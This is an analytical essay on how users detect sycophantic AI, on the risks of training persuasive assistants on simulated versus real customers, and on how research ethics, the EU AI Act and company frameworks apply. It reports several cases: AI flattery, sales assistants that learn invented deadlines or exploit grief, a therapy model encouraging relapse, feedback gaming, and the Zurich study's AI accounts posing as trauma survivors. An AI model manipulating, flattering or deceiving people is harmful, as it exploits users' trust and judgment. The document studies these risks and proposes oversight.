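Customers are the only people who see every conversation they have with an assistant, so it would help a great deal if they could recognize manipulation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied how people spot flattery, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

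The simplest clue was stock praise. One user complained that every answer began by praising the question. Others tested ChatGPT deliberately. Someone who relied on it for a start-up proposed weak business ideas on purpose, and it supported all of them. People also reworded questions to see whether the answer changed, pretended to be somebody else, or checked the answer against a search engine, a book or another company's chatbot. Some compared versions and said that ChatGPT had become more agreeable after a particular month.

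Comparing versions doesn't help with the first release of a frozen policy, though two customers who get contradictory answers from it can at least rule out an update as the cause. Checking another source works under either training method, if the customer has a reason to check.

The posts can't show how often people notice, because people who were fooled had nothing to post about. The experiments by Li and Yin and by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people often miss doctored explanations and false claims. Flattery is also one of the easier things to catch because it appears on the screen, whereas a customer can't see the cheaper kettle that the assistant left out. The start-up founder could set a trap because he or she knew which ideas were bad, but most people ask a shop assistant about kettles because they don't know which one to buy.

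Some people may not want to complain. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation from the chatbot. The affirmation may do them good, and the researchers argue against trying to eliminate it entirely. But the users a company should worry about most may therefore be the least likely to complain.

Other users notice too late, after they have acted. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is valuable evidence about autonomy, but a company that looks only at ratings will miss it. Li and colleagues recommend letting people report a sequence of events without having to point to one offending sentence. That would suit a customer who realizes only after a month that the assistant has been trying to influence her.

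### A mixed procedure

Each method exposes some problems that the other hides, so a company could combine them:

1. It trains the assistant on synthetic customers and keeps all the records.
2. It tests the result on a second simulator, which different people have built from different data.
3. It tests the assistant on people who have agreed to take part, and tells them afterwards what the assistant was doing.
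4. It releases a frozen policy.
5. It then permits limited updates from real use, and compares each one with a control group that still has the frozen release.

Oralytics, a phone-based study meant to get people to brush their teeth for longer, is a partial precedent from digital health. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers prepared it. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decides whether to send each participant a message. Its reward is the number of seconds the person then spends brushing. The algorithm learns from participants, but updates only once a week.

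Trella and colleagues couldn't change the algorithm during the trial without jeopardizing the validity of the results, so they compared candidate algorithms in simulation first. They recommend building a base simulator that imitates existing data as closely as possible, then several variants that each represent a particular concern, for example that people respond very differently from each other or grow tired of the messages. A good algorithm has to do well across the variants, so that the choice doesn't depend on one simulator's mistakes.

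Trella and colleagues had data only on people who had received no messages, so they asked specialists what size of effect was plausible and simulated several possibilities. A shop whose records contain no invented deadlines has the same problem. They also recommend looking beyond the average, at the results for the worst-off quarter of users. This is good practice, but a shop would have to look at a much smaller group to see harm to 2% of its customers.

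Oralytics was a much easier case than a sales assistant. The algorithm could only choose whether to send a message, so it couldn't invent a manipulative sentence. Its reward was also close to what was good for the participants. It was designed to learn during the trial, whereas the mixed procedure starts with a frozen release before any live learning. The precedent supports testing on several simulators and updating slowly under a fixed plan, but it doesn't show that the whole procedure would work for a conversational system.

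Whether the three tests before release are good enough could depend on whether the second simulator is independent of the first. If each test catches 75% of the manipulative strategies that reach it, only 1.6% get through all three ($0.25^3$), so the company catches about 98%. If the two simulators share all their mistakes, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the overall figure falls to about 94%. The company in the earlier example, which kept submitting new strategies until one passed, needed to catch about 96% to do no more harm than live learning over 10 days.

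A second simulator used to test a policy won't stay independent if the developers can see why the policy failed, retrain the policy and try again, because the simulator then becomes part of the training. Someone outside the development team should run the test, report only whether the policy passed, and count the attempts.

The trial on volunteers has a different weakness: it can miss rare strategies. Among 1,000 volunteers with one conversation each, the strategy that appears in one conversation in 500 would be expected to appear twice, and not at all if the team had excluded vulnerable people for their own protection. To find the rarest and most serious cases, the company still has to simulate customers before release and read real conversations carefully afterwards.

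The last stage limits how fast the assistant may learn. Suppose the shop wants to know whether an update has raised the return rate from 5% to 6% of purchases. By the same sample-size formula as before, it needs about 8,300 buyers with the update and 8,300 with the frozen release. A shop with a million customers a year, of whom 5% buy something, has 50,000 buyers, so each comparison takes four months and the shop can properly test about three updates a year. A company with 100,000 customers a day would have enough buyers in three or four days, but would then have to wait several weeks to see which of them returned their purchases.

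## What research ethics and law reach under each method

No law requires a company to follow that mixed procedure. Research ethics and most of the relevant law apply once a real person takes part in a test or a product reaches the market, and a company that trains on synthetic users can do most of its work before then. Live learning involves real people from the start, so more rules could apply to it, but in practice several of them do not cover it either.

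### Who counts as a human subject

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. They usually require approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), before a study starts, and informed consent from participants.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction and uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Showing a customer a countdown to see whether she buys fits that description. A synthetic customer isn't a living individual, so an experiment on ten million of them has no human subjects unless the people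 whose records were used to create them count.

Research ethics rules often won't cover training on synthetic users. If researchers fit a simulator to conversations that nobody can trace to particular people, they aren't using identifiable information. The Common Rule also exempts much research on public records. Digital twins are a harder case, because a model of one named customer, built to predict what she would do if she were short of money, arguably generates private information about her. It's unclear, though, whether a guess counts as information.

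In Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task, collecting choices from people would involve human subjects under the Common Rule, and so would testing the finished adversary on new people. The 324,000 simulated participants used between those two steps would not count as human subjects.

Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. Even if an IRB reviewed the simulated part, it would therefore consider risks to the people whose data went into the simulator, but not to the customers on whom the strategy might later be used.

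Most companies don't have to consult an ethics review board. The federal policy on human-subjects research, in the Social Security Administration's version, covers research that a federal agency "conducts, supports, or otherwise regulates", so a company that funds its own experiments is normally outside it, whether it trains on synthetic users or real ones. Fiske and Hauser write in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that people in commercial experiments have no protections beyond use agreements, which they typically haven't read. That overlooks consumer law, but it is a fair description of research ethics.

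### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Susan Fiske edited the paper that started this argument. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Some people saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others fewer containing negative words. Each time a feed loaded, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For the control groups, Facebook left out posts at random.

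Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Each person wrote roughly 200 words that week, so the drop was about one positive word for every five people. The harm was probably tiny on average, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed.

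According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's IRB didn't review the experiment. The university said in a statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, that this was because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results. Yet the paper credits all three authors, including Hancock, with designing the research. In a report in *The Atlantic*, reproduced by Retraction Watch, Fiske said that the authors had described Cornell's approval as relating to a "pre-existing dataset".

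*Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the outcry over Facebook's News Feed study focused on the lack of real consent and of meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), agreed that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of consent and opting out. But he noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and the paper stands. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014) contrasts the company's eventual apology with an earlier one from its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, who apologized only for poor communication.

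Review failed in this case because the company ran the trial and the academics analysed the results, which left no independent board responsible for the people whose feeds were in the trial. A university that analyses the output of a company's simulator could argue with more justification that it only analysed the results.

### The University of Zurich's AI comments on Reddit

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich saw a proposal beforehand. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the request arrived in April 2024 and covered four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization, one of which involved AI agents in online forums.

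From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, but the accounts passed as human. The moderators' *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) says that one account claimed to be a rape survivor and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

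The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI reply with ordinary human comments:

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

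These results cover 478 of the 1,061 posts that the AI answered, because people had deleted the rest. The comparison with human commenters is loose because they chose which posts to answer. Personal details made almost no difference, which is somewhat reassuring but also means the researchers profiled people for very little benefit.

To find a reply to each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. Across 1,061 posts, the system wrote about 17,000 drafts, of which roughly 16,000 never reached anyone. A researcher read each winning reply before an account posted it. People complained about the profiling and the comments they saw, not about the discarded drafts.

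404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions given to the model that guessed users' characteristics. The instructions falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

The ethics committee identified the right problems. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully respect the platform's rules. But such advice isn't binding at the university. The researchers broke the forum's rules and ran the study without telling anyone there. They also switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

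The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's view that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal and didn't justify suppressing the results. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers then apologized, dropped the paper and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the committee promised stricter review and consultation with online communities.

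The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people without their consent. That was clearly better for the forum's users. By the same standard, though, a team could test invented stories of trauma on a million simulated Reddit users to find the most persuasive one, and no one would have grounds to complain until the team posted it.

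### The EU's AI Act before and after release

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not regulate that kind of search. Article 2(8) says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reads this as excluding experimentation, initial training and later training to improve a model. A recital explaining the exclusion also includes product development, so it can cover a shop that isn't doing scientific research.

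Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, developers may experiment during research and development with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but didn't change Article 2(8). Other EU law still applies, so a company that fits a simulator to customers' records has to comply with data protection rules.

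Once the system is released, the company has to follow the Act however it trained the system. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
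4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Omnibus left this wording unchanged too. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply to a company whose assistant taught itself to manipulate. The second condition covers effects as well as aims, and under the guidelines no human needs to have intended the manipulation. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that learns to game human feedback during training. Williams and colleagues' therapy model, which encouraged people to return to gambling or drugs, would be a strong candidate for the ban if a company released it.

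The fourth condition probably excludes the kettle shop, since buying an unnecessary kettle isn't significant harm. Consumer law is stricter. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims that an offer will expire very soon, whatever the product costs, so it covers the shop's invented deadline.

Under the same directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader exploits a misfortune it is aware of and that impairs the customer's judgment. The case of the widow whom the assistant asks about tea fits this description, except that the shop's managers may not know about her loss or that the assistant has learned to use it. A company that never reads its transcripts may therefore be in a better legal position than one that does.

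### Consent for real-world tests

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, and warns that the line between it and laboratory development is often unclear.

Under Articles 60 and 61, a company must submit a plan to the authorities, and a test may normally last up to six months. The company must tell participants what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed, and must get their informed consent before they take part. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted.

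These rules would have dealt with most of the complaints about the Zurich experiment, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 60 originally covered those in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exams. The Omnibus extended it to high-risk AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests in a further group of regulated products. None of these groups includes an ordinary AI sales assistant or companion, but Annex III does cover a chatbot meant to influence how people vote.

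The rules also concern tests before a system goes on the market. Live learning happens afterwards, so Article 61 doesn't require a company to ask its customers to consent to it, even for a high-risk system. But the Act lets a high-risk system that keeps learning change without a new assessment only if its provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This condition is much easier to meet for a system that learns within fixed limits than for an assistant that may learn anything that raises sales.

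High-risk status also makes offline training more visible, because the provider's technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimize for and how it was trained. The provider must prepare this documentation before release, but the Omnibus has postponed the duty to December 2027 for systems in Annex III.

### Very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, has extra rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Instagram and Amazon's store. A shop that sells only its own stock isn't a platform.

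These companies must assess systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights, elections and mental well-being, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take steps to reduce the risks and pay for an annual independent audit. Regulators can ask how a company designed and tested its algorithms, which could include tests on synthetic users. Approved researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks, but it is less clear whether they could obtain transcripts of simulated conversations.

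Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against providers of AI built into these platforms. It also supervises most assistants whose provider made the underlying model. It can request information and carry out inspections.

For three kinds of assistant, the two acts work out roughly as follows:

| Assistant | Training on synthetic users | Test on real people before release | Live learning after release |
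| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shop's sales assistant | Outside the AI Act | No consent rule in the AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| A campaign's assistant for voters | Provider must document it before release, from December 2027 | Official approval and informed consent | The ban, and limits on unplanned changes from December 2027 |
| AI characters on a very large platform | Regulators can ask how the company tested them | No consent rule in the AI Act | The ban, yearly risk assessments and audits |

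### Company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have also written their own rules for what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not. The threshold concerns models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm on a large scale.

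OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The company removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies, its rules for model behavior, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research, and its thresholds through 2025 didn't include persuasion.

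The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, and all three companies signed it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act.

The three companies' frameworks set their thresholds by what a model can do, not by whether it learned on synthetic users. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, where the danger depends on the finished model, but it doesn't cover a shop that trains a small public model to sell its products. El and Zou did something similar in an hour or two on one graphics processor, far below the scale that such frameworks, or the EU's code, were written for.

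### Proposals for closing the gap

The least intrusive reform would be a duty to keep records. A company that trained an assistant to influence people wouldn't need permission to start training, but it would have to record the reward, where its synthetic users came from, how many trials it ran and which tests earlier versions failed, and keep the transcripts. A regulator could ask for these records after a complaint. The AI Office can already demand information from companies it supervises, but that power is much less useful if a company deleted everything at launch.

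Storing the 83 million conversations in the hypothetical search of 10,000 wordings would cost about ten dollars a month, compared with 830,000 dollars for running them. At about six kilobytes of text each, they would fill 500 gigabytes, and cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Staff time and legal advice would cost more. Companies would also want to keep the records confidential, with good reason, because a published simulator could help others manipulate the same population.

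The main objection is that such a duty would burden harmless testing. Most simulations are routine, like Shopify's comparisons of page layouts, and some, such as Abdulhai and colleagues' training against deception, are meant to protect people. An article in *Nature*, led by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, made a similar argument after the Facebook study. It warned, as quoted by the IU McKinney School of Law, that the "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research and reinforce the idea that research is dangerous.

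This is a good reason to make the duty narrow. It could apply only when the reward depends on what a person does or believes and the score feeds back automatically into the assistant's training. That would exempt comparing two page layouts or asking synthetic customers about a finished advertisement. It would still cover Abdulhai and colleagues' work, because their reward depends on what buyers believe. A short form would be enough for a project like theirs, and the Omnibus already allows smaller companies with high-risk systems to provide simplified documentation.

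A more ambitious reform would model a rule against manipulation on the Omnibus's new ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. That ban covers systems whose design or training makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule for manipulation, a company that rewarded only completed sales, and never checked how the assistant achieved them, would find it hard to plead ignorance. But manipulation is much harder to recognize than an intimate image, and companies could reasonably complain that they didn't know what the law required.

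Regulators could also offer to supervise the training. The Omnibus requires every member state to have access to at least one "regulatory sandbox" by August 2027, where companies can train and test systems before release under a plan agreed with the authorities. The AI Office may run another. A sandbox would let officials see a simulator in use and learn what to look for, although companies with something to hide are unlikely to apply.

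Universities already have ethics committees, so their problem is different. In Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, John Noble says the system follows "a 1970's model". Noble is a retired researcher who attended meetings of the group that wrote the Belmont Report, the founding document of US research ethics. Zurich could have prevented much of the trouble by making its committee's advice binding. Simulation studies would need a review that also considers people outside the study. Stanford University has tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to address possible harm to society before they receive certain grants.

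Rules for one method would also affect how often companies use the other. If regulators required consent for live learning and nothing for simulation, companies would move more of their search into simulators, where nobody else sees it. If they regulated only simulation, companies could most easily avoid the paperwork by experimenting on customers. A duty to keep records would therefore have to cover both methods, and trials on real people would also have to require consent.
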